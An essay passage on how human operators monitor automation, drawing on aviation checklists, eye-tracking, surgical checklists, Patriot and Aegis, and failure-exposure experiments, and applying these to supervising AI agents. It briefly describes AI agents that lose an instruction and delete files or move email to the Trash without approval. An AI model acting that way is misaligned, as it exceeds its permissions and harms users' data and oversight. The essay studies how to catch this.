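Not all of these deviations were mistakes. A pilot may skip a call because air traffic control is talking to him. Still, crews caught deviations in checklists and monitoring least often, and they depend on these procedures to catch other deviations.

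In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without properly checking it. One captain replied "Closed" to "Doors?" with his eyes on his flight bag, while a cargo door was open. Another looked straight at a switch and said "On" when it was off, probably because he saw what he expected to see. Berman and Dismukes recommend pointing at each item while answering, as one pilot did, because it slows the checklist and draws both pilots' eyes to the setting.

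Checklists can also fail to catch a wrong mode. At one airline, only a few of the Boeing 737s required the first officer to switch the cabin pressurisation to flight mode after starting the engines. On one flight the first officer left this out, perhaps from habit, and the crew didn't notice the omission during two checklists that covered the same panel.

The same system was involved in the loss of a Helios Airways 737 on 14 August 2005. In Berman and Dismukes's retelling, mechanics have left the pressurisation selector on manual. The captain hears "Pressurization?", glances at a different knob and replies "Set". Both pilots pass out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbs. "Set" is a poor response for this item because a pilot can say it without reading the mode, but would have to look at the selector to say "Auto" truthfully.

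### Saying changes aloud

A call-out announces a change aloud so that the whole crew registers it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Standard Calls* (2000) includes mode changes among the things pilots should call. It adds that a missing call may mean that equipment has failed or that the other pilot is incapacitated, so the pilot who expected the call should prompt for it.

Call-outs work when they are due at a known moment. When a mode changes unexpectedly, no one is waiting for the call, and a pilot can announce only a change she has seen. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews in *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs*. The crews kept track of the automation in various ways, relied little on the mode display, and paid it very little attention when they were not expecting a change.

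In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-3*, an advisory committee on airline training calls the research on call-outs mixed. In trials, crews who called out every mode change were more aware of the modes. In normal service, they tended to drop the calls when they were busy, especially near airports. Airlines also reported that pilots found announcing changes that everyone expected to be a burden. On the flights Berman and Dismukes observed, 211 of the 391 monitoring deviations were omitted call-outs.

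As a compromise, the committee suggests that crews speak up for unexpected changes and for critical manoeuvres such as abandoning a landing. For routine changes, they could point to the display, or say nothing if they have already briefed the change. This would save effort, but it depends on pilots noticing unexpected changes, which are the ones they are most likely to miss. Pilots can also read a label aloud without taking in what it means, and the committee warns that understanding what the new mode will do matters more than the call itself.

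### Whether a second person helps

Two people together can miss less than one person alone if they don't miss the same things. Suppose each pilot overlooks 35 per cent of mode changes, about the rate Boeing researchers have reported. If the two pilots' lapses are independent, both will miss the same change about 12 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.35). If they always look in the same places at the same times, the figure stays at 35 per cent.

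Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, measured where both pilots look. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews flew arrivals into London Heathrow in a simulator, with and without the autopilot, and the pilots took turns flying and monitoring. The table shows how many seconds, out of 375, each pilot spent on average looking at the two main displays. The attitude display shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking, and the navigation display shows where it is going.

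| | Attitude display, flying by hand | Attitude display, autopilot on | Navigation display, flying by hand | Navigation display, autopilot on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying | 213 | 48 | 18 | 52 |
| Pilot monitoring | 58 | 40 | 36 | 50 |

When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying looked much less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot shifted his attention the same way instead of compensating by watching the attitude display more closely. Together, they looked at the attitude display for 88 seconds, compared with 271 seconds in manual flight.

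Jarvis explains this with a model in which people look at a display more if it is eye-catching, if they expect to find something new there and if the information is valuable, and less if looking takes effort. With the autopilot on, the attitude display rarely shows anything unexpected, and both pilots learn this from experience. Jarvis therefore considers it unrealistic for regulators to tell pilots to watch the instruments as closely as they would in manual flight. The same objection applies to advising pilots to keep scanning the mode display, unless a procedure specifies when to do it.

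The study is limited as evidence about missed changes, because the pilots had no fault to find and similar totals over six minutes don't prove that both pilots looked at the same display at the same moment. But it shows that assigning someone to monitor does not by itself create an independent check. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a related pattern in another experiment on two-person crews, in which the people monitoring looked longer at a tracking task than the people doing it by hand.

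Rank also hinders monitoring. Berman and Dismukes found that captains caught 27.9 per cent of the deviations made by a first officer who was flying, while first officers caught only 12.1 per cent of their captains' deviations.

Some trainers have tried to teach pilots better ways of looking at their instruments. A NASA review of such training describes monitoring as "sense-making, not scanning", meaning that pilots should look for the answer to a question, such as whether the aircraft is doing what its mode implies. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator study that took this approach. Before and after training, nineteen first officers monitored a colleague who was secretly working for the researchers and who sometimes entered the wrong mode or failed to act. This tests monitoring more realistically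 than counting call-outs does, because the first officer has to disagree with the person flying.

### Checklists in hospitals

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation, and their results have varied widely. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the team stop three times, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after the checklist was introduced in eight hospitals around the world.

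Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller benefit in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, which compared operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted checklists. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

How hospitals adopted the checklist is a likely reason for the gap. The eight hospitals had local teams who trained staff to use it. Ontario's hospitals had to report their compliance to the government, and nearly all reported using the checklist almost every time, but a ticked form does not show that a surgical team stopped and talked. Patients in Ontario were also less likely to die before the checklist was introduced, which left less room for improvement, and neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that did not introduce it.

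Handovers are closer to a rule change during use, because somebody takes over a task that has changed while she was away. The FAA's advisory committee recommends a formal briefing, with required items, for any pilot who returns to the seat after a break. The best-known evidence comes from hospital doctors changing shift. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) had doctors at nine hospitals hand over each patient in a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, what remains to be done, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The doctor taking over then repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions.

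The programme also included training and observation, so the fixed order can't be credited with all of its results. The last two steps in that order are still worth copying. The speaker says what could change, and the listener repeats it in their own words. Unlike a ticked box, this shows the speaker whether the listener has understood.

### A structured protocol for working with AI

Companies have begun to prescribe how their staff should work with AI. Farach, Cambon and colleagues at Microsoft tested one such procedure on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. (*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026). The employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. All had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Half the pairs used it however they liked, while the other half had to meet on a video call, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot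 write a first draft from the transcript.

Pairs did worse with the structured protocol. Each group had 97 pairs, of which 93 produced a document without the protocol and 71 produced one with it. The documents written with the protocol also scored lower, at 10.7 points out of 22 compared with 15.6.

The experiment had several flaws. All the unstructured pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. To explain all of it, the effect of tiredness would need to be about three times as large as the largest time-of-day effects psychologists have measured. An AI model graded the documents and gave longer ones higher scores, and the unstructured pairs wrote more. Allowing for length reduces the gap from 5.0 to 3.3 points.

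Of the 62 protocol pairs that produced a document and reported how they had worked, 23 could not meet online at all and 22 followed the procedure as intended. Those 22 scored 12.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for the unstructured pairs with similar records. This comparison is weak because the 22 may have differed from the rest in other ways, but it suggests that technical trouble was not the only problem.

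This is only indirect evidence about rule changes, because Copilot's rules stayed the same and the protocol was meant to improve a document rather than catch mistakes. But it shows that a procedure can burden people when it requires them to coordinate under time pressure. A checklist for AI users should be short enough for one person to complete in a minute or two.

### A checklist for the moment an agent's rules change

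The untested example below is for one person supervising an AI agent that can edit files and send email. Before starting work, the user puts one old, worthless file in a test folder and gives the agent access to that folder.

The operator runs the checklist when the mode label changes, when the agent reports that it has summarised the session, when she learns of an update or a settings change, and when she returns from a break. She also runs it every half hour and before any irreversible action, even if nothing seems to have changed.

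1. **Agent?** "Paused." Look at the activity log and see that it has stopped growing.
2. **Mode?** Read the label aloud, for example "accept edits". Do not answer "checked".
3. **Allowed without asking?** Say it in your own words, for example "it can change and delete files". If you don't know, look it up now.
4. **Recent actions?** Open the project folder and the Sent mail. Answer "all approved", or name the action that was not.
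5. **Standing instructions?** "Retyped."
6. **Trial?** Ask the agent to tidy only the test folder. The right answer is "it proposed a deletion and waited". If it deleted the file, close the program and remove the agent's access.
7. **"Checklist complete."** Let the agent go back to work.

After an interruption, start again at item 1. This is practical only because the list is short.

Items 2 and 3 deal with changes that the product announces. Items 4 and 6 are meant to catch unannounced changes, because the user checks what the agent has done instead of relying on a label. The trial in item 6 can miss a lost instruction, because the agent may still wait for approval much of the time, as the agents in the inbox experiment did. If it deletes without asking one time in three, it will pass a single trial two times in three, and three independent trials in a row about 30 per cent of the time.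 A failed trial is good evidence that the rule has gone, but a passed one proves little, so item 4 deserves the most care.

When two people supervise the agent, they should split the checklist instead of going through it together. One reads the mode label while the other opens the folder and the Sent mail, and each writes down an answer before hearing the other's.

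## Can operators be taught to predict what each mode will do?

A user who follows the checklist for AI agents has to say in her own words what the current mode allows. The screen shows only the mode's name, so she has to know this already. Airline pilots are a good test of how well people learn what modes do, because they train on their autopilot's modes and use them on every flight.

### Explaining a surprise

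Mauro and colleagues gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of flights on which a working autopilot did something unexpected, and asked them to list every cause they could think of. Each pilot received three of the five cases. The researchers analysed 178 of the questionnaires. The table shows how many pilots gave only sound explanations and how many gave none.

| What the autopilot did | Only sound explanations | No sound explanation |
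|---|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway, after a sharp turn towards it | 83% | 9% |
| Climbed on without levelling off, after a new altitude during altitude capture | 49% | 42% |
| Flew straight ahead when the pilot ordered a turn just after take-off | 48% | 32% |
| Kept its heading after the pilot entered a new runway | 29% | 58% |
| Missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% | 61% |

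The radio beam is the easiest case because a pilot flying by hand would also overshoot it if she came in fast and at a sharp angle. The last two cases depend on calculations inside the flight computer. Changing the runway, for example, can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the computer may then hold the last heading. If the pilot makes the change early enough, no gap appears. The same input works on some flights and fails on others, for no reason the pilot can see.

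The pilots had between 205 and 20,500 flight hours, but neither those hours, their time in automated aircraft, nor where they had learned about automation predicted how well they did. Only eight said they knew little about automation.

This result suggests that the courses these pilots had taken left similar gaps. It doesn't show that training is useless, because the researchers did not compare particular courses. The questionnaire was easier than a real flight because the pilots knew something had gone wrong and had time to think. But some of the cases may not have applied to the aircraft they flew, and blank answers counted as wrong.

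Better predictions could prevent many surprises. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 reports that airline crews had filed about unexpected behaviour by the automation, and identified a cause in 213 of them. In 66 per cent of those, the pilots had made a mistake in operating the system. About half of these mistakes happened while the pilots were carrying out an instruction from air traffic control. Crews choose which events to report, so the exact shares are uncertain.

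### Four things to know about a mode

Mauro and colleagues argue that pilots need to know what each mode controls, which data it uses, which target it pursues, and what it will do when it reaches the target or fails to. They don't need the engineering details. The table gives this information for Capture mode during a climb, on the autopilot Rushby analysed, and for auto mode in Claude Code.

| What to know | Capture mode | Auto mode |
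|---|---|---|
| What it controls | The climb | Which of the agent's actions go ahead without the user's approval |
| Which data it uses | The present altitude, and the altitude at which Capture came on, which no display shows | The proposed action, and whatever remains of the conversation |
| Which target it pursues | The altitude in the window, if it is above the stored one | The user's task, as the conversation or its summary now describes it |
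| What happens at the end | It levels off at the target. If the pilot selects an altitude below the stored one, the autopilot returns to Vertical Speed and climbs without limit | After repeated blocks, the agent goes back to asking the user, until she approves an action |

A pilot still can't predict every case because one altitude is hidden from her, but she can recognise the dangerous one. If the label has gone back to Vertical Speed during a climb and the altitude in the window is below the aircraft, nothing will stop the climb. She can check this without knowing the hidden altitude, and the check would probably have caught the 1989 climb if either pilot had made it.

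Users of auto mode would probably get the row on data wrong more often than any other, because an instruction typed an hour ago can easily feel like a permanent setting.

Trippe and Mauro warn that knowing the four items is not enough. The pilot must also know where each piece of information appears, look at it in time and interpret it correctly. Training in the four items therefore addresses gaps in understanding but would not prevent the lapses of attention that the eye-tracking studies found.

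### Learning steps and learning how the system works

Airlines have mostly taught automation as a set of procedures. Mumaw complained in 2000 that pilots moving to computerised cockpits learned how to use a mode, but little about why it exists or when to choose it. Airlines expected them to pick up the rest on the job, where the system gives little feedback and is so complex that it looks inconsistent. Bender (2025) was still calling for dedicated lessons on automation concepts for pilots learning to fly on instruments.

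Procedures are quick to teach and test, and they can work even for a pilot who does not understand the situation. But a list of steps gives its user no way to tell when a step has stopped applying, which happens when the rules change.

*The Acquisition of Robust and Flexible Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, Huss and colleagues, 2008) describes how poorly such lists transfer. The Boeing 777's flight computer has 102 procedures. Pilots need about 25 of them for certification, and instructors hope they will work out the rest, which pilots find very hard. For instance, they can easily line the aircraft up with a runway but struggle to approach an ordinary point on the route from a given direction, although the steps are identical.

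Taatgen and colleagues ran three experiments on a simulated flight computer, comparing instructions that listed the actions in order with instructions that also stated when each action applied and what it should produce. People with the fuller instructions did better, especially on problems that differed from those they had practised.

An ordinary instruction for Claude Code would be "To leave plan mode, press Shift+Tab." A fuller one would be "If the agent is still planning and no approval question is on the screen, press Shift+Tab. The status bar should then show a different mode." Once the question has appeared, pressing Shift+Tab can approve the plan, and only the fuller instruction would keep a user from doing that by accident.

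Instructions that state the expected result also seem to make people look for it. The procedures in these experiments told people to check the navigation display before the final step. According to Taatgen's summary of the project, people with plain lists did so in 46 per cent of trials, and those with the extended instructions in 71 per cent. An operator who expects a particular result has a reason to notice a different one, which matters when a system changes silently. However, the simulated computer kept the same rules throughout, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about operators whose system has changed.

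### What lessons in principles have achieved

Several NASA studies tested courses on how cockpit automation works. In *Learning About Cockpit Automation*, Casner (2003) randomly divided sixteen pilots into two groups. One group learned the principles of cockpit automation from a book and practised them on five flights in a small aircraft. Both groups then tried to operate a simulation of a jet's automation, which neither had been taught to use. The trained pilots completed 77 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 54 per cent for the others.

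The untrained pilots did well when a button's label gave away the answer and badly when it did not. The trained pilots did about equally well with and without such labels, which suggests that they understood what they were doing. Their course had taught them to ask where they were going and how they would get there. One of them, stuck for about thirty seconds on how to rejoin a planned route, asked these two questions aloud and quickly found the solution.

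The trained pilots had little success with tasks that had no counterpart in the small aircraft. The comparison group had received no automation training, so the study shows that the course helped, but not that it worked better than an equally long course in procedures.

Casner's *Teaching Cockpit Automation in the Classroom* (2003) measured prediction more directly. Eight pilots who taught flying in small aircraft attended 18 hours of classes without touching any equipment. After one practice flight in a Boeing 747 simulator, they flew a second one while the experimenter questioned them. They answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly, and 81 per cent of those about what the aircraft would do if nobody touched the controls. These are good results for people who had never flown an airliner, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the classes contributed.

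Results with experienced airline pilots are less encouraging. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Feary, McCrobie and colleagues tested 27 pilots of the MD-11, an airliner whose flight computer often surprised its crews. Some of the pilots spent about two hours the night before with a computer tutor on how the aircraft manages climbs and descents. The researchers stopped a simulated flight at eight points and asked each pilot what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

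Pilots were asked to set up the mode display as it would look after the next event. Those with the tutor were right 86 per cent of the time and those without it 79 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they had to say which behaviour, speed and altitude to expect next, pilots with the tutor scored 77 per cent and those without it 79 per cent. Pilots who had both the tutor and a clearer display did best.

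The groups were small, and the pilots without training had more MD-11 experience, averaging 1,672 hours against 1,022 for the trained pilots. This may have hidden some benefit of the training. Still, two hours of explanation seems to do little for pilots who already know an aircraft well.

A more recent lesson produced a larger gain on an easier test. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation* (2025), Billman, Corry and colleagues gave 38 airline pilots an online tutorial on anticipating problems during a descent. The pilots' average score on a multiple-choice test rose from 53.9 per cent before the tutorial to 80.0 per cent at least two days afterwards, and all but one improved.

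Part of that gain may come from taking a similar test twice, because no group took both tests without the tutorial. The largest improvement was on concepts that the tutorial introduced. Billman and colleagues say the most important open question is how the tutorial affects performance in a simulator. It may not improve performance, since *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck* reports an experiment in which training alone did not produce the intended behaviour in the cockpit, and sometimes produced the opposite.

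Training in principles therefore seems to help most when people are new to a system or face an unfamiliar task. There is much less evidence that it helps an experienced operator predict a mode change on a busy flight.

### Patriot and Aegis

Operators also learn from their organisation how far to trust a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track approaching aircraft and missiles and can classify them as friendly or hostile. Both have a mode in which a person must order each launch and another in which the system fires by itself unless someone stops it.

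The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic firing the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said Patriot training relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for enemy targets, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system misidentified the target and a person confirmed the engagement. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

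The Navy gives people a larger part in identifying aircraft. Several sailors work on each one, and they can identify it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that signals an aircraft to identify itself may be faulty, and tells crews to have other aircraft check visually. If there is no time for this, crews must assume the aircraft is hostile.

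In 1988, while fighting Iranian ships, the USS *Vincennes*, a Navy cruiser with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

These cases can't isolate the effect of training, because the two services face different threats, the 1991 manual came after the *Vincennes* disaster, and an official review also blamed Patriot's displays, software and operating rules. But they suggest that a general attitude towards a system is a poor substitute for knowing how it works. The Patriot operators, who accepted a wrong identification, and the *Vincennes* crew, who overlooked a correct one, both needed to check what the identification was based on. This is the second of Mauro and colleagues' four items.

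### Teaching people where an AI adviser goes wrong

An AI that only gives advice may have no modes to learn. The equivalent training teaches people which kinds of cases the AI gets right and wrong. Researchers call this onboarding when it happens before people start using the system.

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried a version in which people looked for the AI's errors themselves. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. They judged ten reviews, did eight exercises and then judged ten more. For each of the twenty reviews, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on eight of each ten reviews.

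In each exercise, participants saw the AI's answer and, highlighted in colour, the ten words that had influenced it most. They corrected any highlights that seemed wrong and decided whether the answer was right. The program then showed them what they had missed. A comparison group judged the same eight reviews in the normal way, without feedback.

The exercises did not work. With the AI's advice, participants were right on 67 per cent of reviews before the exercises and 63 per cent afterwards. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38 per cent of the time before the exercises and 30 per cent afterwards. They also still underestimated the AI, which they thought was right about 60 per cent of the time.

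It is less certain that the exercises did harm. The change from the first set of reviews to the second did not differ significantly between people who did the exercises and people who did not, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average.

A likely reason for the failure is that the exercises taught people to expect too many mistakes. To show what the AI's mistakes looked like, He and colleagues made it wrong in four of the eight exercises, although it was wrong on only two reviews in ten elsewhere. Lessons like this need many examples of mistakes, so they should probably also state how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use, though He and colleagues did not test this.

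The participants' greater caution would have helped them if the AI had become much worse after the lesson, but only by luck, because the exercises gave them no way to tell whether it had.

### When the lesson is out of date

An autopilot's makers wrote down the rules for its modes, however complicated those may be. Feary and colleagues cite an analysis that found 289 rules for choosing targets and modes in the MD-11's vertical guidance. Nobody would memorise them all, but a course designer could group them into a few kinds of behaviour and be confident that nothing was missing.

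A learned AI model has no such list. Its developers can test where it makes mistakes, but only in the cases they try. For an AI agent, a course can cover the permission modes much as it would an autopilot's, since the software follows fixed rules about when to ask for approval. But in auto mode, a second AI model judges which actions to block, and the most a course can offer about those decisions is examples and error rates.

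An update can make a lesson about fixed rules false, as happened when Claude Code began applying a company's ban on auto mode to sessions already running. Updates can also make knowledge of a model's weaknesses out of date.

Experience with one system can also mislead people about another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. They also describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its automated steering. The recall was a software update that changed the warnings and the conditions for turning the feature on, and could suspend drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla required no training, and drivers did not have to read the written summary they received.

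Retraining everybody after each update would take a lot of time. A two-hour lesson like the MD-11 tutor, repeated after monthly updates, would take each operator about three working days a year. The same questions may stay useful after the answers change, as they did for the pilot who used his two questions from a small aircraft to find his way around a jet.

Mauro and colleagues' four items could serve the same purpose for an AI agent. After an update, the agent's user would ask what it can now do without her approval, what information it relies on, how it interprets its task, and what it does when something blocks it. The release notes will probably cover only some of these. Where they don't, she knows which part of her old understanding to distrust and can test it on files she doesn't mind losing. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI agents.

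## Does practising with failures work better than being warned about them?

Lessons and briefings tell operators that a system can go wrong, while failure exposure has them experience a real failure during training, before one can do harm. Researchers seem to disagree about whether this helps. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote it, also ran experiments in Berlin in which people who had experienced failures checked the system more carefully afterwards.

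### Two missed alarms

The Berlin experiments use a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. It runs by itself, but occasionally a valve sticks or a sensor breaks. A decision aid then raises an alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see their readings for ten seconds at a time. She must also attend to two small side tasks at the same time.

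*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a test of 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for not following the instructions. The students spent four hours learning to find faults by hand, then learned to use a diagnostic aid on another day. The researchers told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid caught all ten faults in training. For the other half, it missed two of the ten without any sign, and the experimenter's feedback after each training unit made sure they knew about the misses.

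The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only warned | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute to check the system, just before each of the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
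| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The difference at the first missed alarm is large, although the percentages represent only eight of ten people and two of eleven. Because every student received the warning, the result doesn't show that it was useless, but most of those who received only the warning were unprepared.

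By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned about failures had nearly caught up with those who had practised with them. Experiencing one failure on the job had apparently taught them what the other group had learned in training. The main benefit of practising with failures may therefore be that the first one happens where it does no harm. This matters considerably if the system is an airliner, or an AI agent with access to a real inbox.

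### Only the kind of failure they had met

All the students saw the aid miss two alarms before it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nearly three-quarters still followed the diagnosis, and those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the rest. Their training had taught them to watch the plant while the aid was silent, but not to doubt the answers it gave.

Bahner and colleagues compared this experiment with an earlier one by the same group, also with 24 people, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. People who had seen these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. They did not look at the plant more often while the aid was silent, though this second finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

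| Failure met in training | Watching the plant while the aid is silent | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm | More | No change |
| Wrong diagnosis | No change | More |

In a later study, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulated plant and took the test a week afterwards. Some trained with an aid that never failed, some with one that gave wrong diagnoses and some with one that missed faults. Those who trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors overall than missed faults.

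People seem to judge each function of a device separately, by its own record. This is often sensible. If a pharmacist's software fails to warn her about a dangerous drug combination, she has learned something about its warnings and much less about the substitutes it recommends. But it limits how much practising with failures can help an operator whose system changes its rules, because the next change may affect a function she has never seen fail.

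An AI agent that sorts email has at least two such functions. It proposes what to delete, and it asks before deleting. A user who has practised with an agent that stopped asking will probably look in the Trash folder, but she may still approve bad proposals when the agent does ask.

Trainers can't rehearse every cause of a change, but they may not need to, because different causes often produce the same sign. For example, context compaction, a colleague's new setting and a vendor's update can all lead the system to move emails to the Trash without approval. So it makes sense to choose practice failures by where the operator would have to look, and to cover each place at least once. This recommendation is an inference from experiments on a simulated spacecraft whose decision aid kept the same rules throughout.

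### One wrong diagnosis at the start

In both of those Berlin experiments, the exposure took place in a separate training phase. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey moved it to the start of the work itself. They divided 88 students into four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis first, followed by five correct ones for one group and twenty for the other. The other two groups received only the five or twenty correct diagnoses. At the end, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis.

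Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed it (20.4 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one failure (4.5 per cent). The numbers are small, but the difference is statistically significant.

In the two groups that worked longest, students who had experienced the early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to confirm each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. They took about as long as the others to decide. In their fuller account of the experiment, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) estimate that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one wrong one. The students' checking did not decline as their trust returned.

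This is close to what a trainer would want, because the students came to trust a good aid again and kept checking it. Whether the habit would last for months is less certain. The whole laboratory session lasted about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which take months or years to develop in real work had to develop in that time.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one at the end. Among students who saw no early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after twenty. The researchers had expected more students to follow it after the longer run, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

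Checking the readings did not always protect students in this experiment from the aid's mistakes. Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings that would have exposed it, but the other five had. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five could not say correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was much lower.

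In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened all the information they needed to catch the mistake. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Students who caught the mistake had spent longer on each reading. Operators who have practised with failures will probably check more, but a trainer can't tell from the number of checks alone whether they took in what they saw.

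### What the disagreement comes down to

The review and the experiments are mostly compatible. Exposure to failures reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it, so the review's statement that training can't *prevent* it is literally true. The review also mentions training and instructions together, while the experiments separate them. In the Berlin studies, everyone was told to check the aid, but only the people who also saw it fail followed that instruction more fully.

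Longer training does not seem to help. Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 non-pilots practise a flight simulation by hand for ten minutes and then train with its automation for either 30 or 60 minutes. Participants had to notice automation malfunctions while steering and managing fuel. Singh and colleagues report more complacency among people whose automation was consistently very reliable, but no benefit from the longer training. The lack of benefit is unsurprising for people with very reliable automation, since an extra half-hour with a system that nearly always works mostly gives them more evidence that they can leave it alone.

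On this evidence, the review is right about warnings but too pessimistic about practice. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments that favour failure exposure come mainly from one laboratory and tested students on one kind of task. The final failures were sometimes the same kind as those in training, and when the kind differed, the benefit disappeared. None of the experiments directly tested what happens when a system's rules change.

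### Emergencies that pilots can see coming

Airline pilots regularly practise failures, usually in standard scenarios. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail on the next take-off practises acting on the failure, but not the other three steps after a change, which are noticing, understanding and predicting.

A NASA psychologist and two airline pilots tested eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on emergencies they had practised in training. The 747 pilots responded well when an emergency came in the familiar way, but when it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

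Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch institute TNO then tried a less predictable kind of practice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which most of them did not know well. When one engine fails, such an aircraft pulls to one side, and below a certain speed the pilot can no longer hold it straight. All twenty practised for about half an hour with engine or rudder failures.

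Ten of the pilots heard beforehand which failure was coming and how to handle it, and repeated the same scenarios. The other ten heard only that something would go wrong. For this second group, the kind of failure, its timing, the side it affected and the wind changed from run to run, and the instructor explained each new problem only after the pilots had tried to deal with it. The second group took longer to name the faults during practice.

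In the test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had practised this combination or the landing it required. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three of them reacted by adding power, which made the pull to one side worse.

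In a separate test, the airspeed indicator slowly went wrong, a fault unrelated to engines or rudders. The two groups did about equally well, both taking around two minutes to identify the fault. Varied practice had taught pilots a principle that held across many situations, but it had not made them better at handling surprises in general. The study also tested them on the same day as the practice, so it did not measure how long the advantage lasts.

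### Autopilot failures without foreknowledge

*The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (van Leeuwen, 2020), a Delft master's thesis, is closer to the subject of changing modes. Twenty private pilots spent two hours learning an autopilot and met five faults that affected it. Half were told in advance what would fail and what to do. The other half had to work it out, then received the explanation and tried again. Both groups then flew six test flights with one fault each, four of them new and two repeated.

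The pilots who had worked things out for themselves did slightly better with the new faults and slightly worse with the repeated ones. Van Leeuwen had predicted this pattern, but none of the overall differences was statistically significant.

In one test, the satellite navigation failed silently and the autopilot flew straight on where it should have turned. Three of the ten pilots who had solved problems in training ended up in the wrong place because they did not switch to another source of navigation, compared with five of the other ten. In another test, the part that moves the ailerons jammed just after take-off. The problem-solvers took a median of 12 seconds to react to the autopilot, compared with 31 seconds for the other group. This difference in reaction time was the only significant difference in any single flight. The thesis made 16 such comparisons, and if they were independent,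 the chance of at least one false positive would be about 56 per cent. Six of the problem-solvers could not explain what had happened, compared with three in the other group.

Several things may explain why this result is so much weaker than the one with the propeller aircraft. The propeller test depended on one principle, which the pilots had already seen from several angles, while the four new autopilot faults had different causes and called for different responses. Van Leeuwen's pilots also knew the system less well than they needed to, since they answered only six or seven of ten questions about it correctly, and some struggled with the autopilot before anything had failed. The problem-solvers found the preferred solution in only 42 per cent of the training scenarios.

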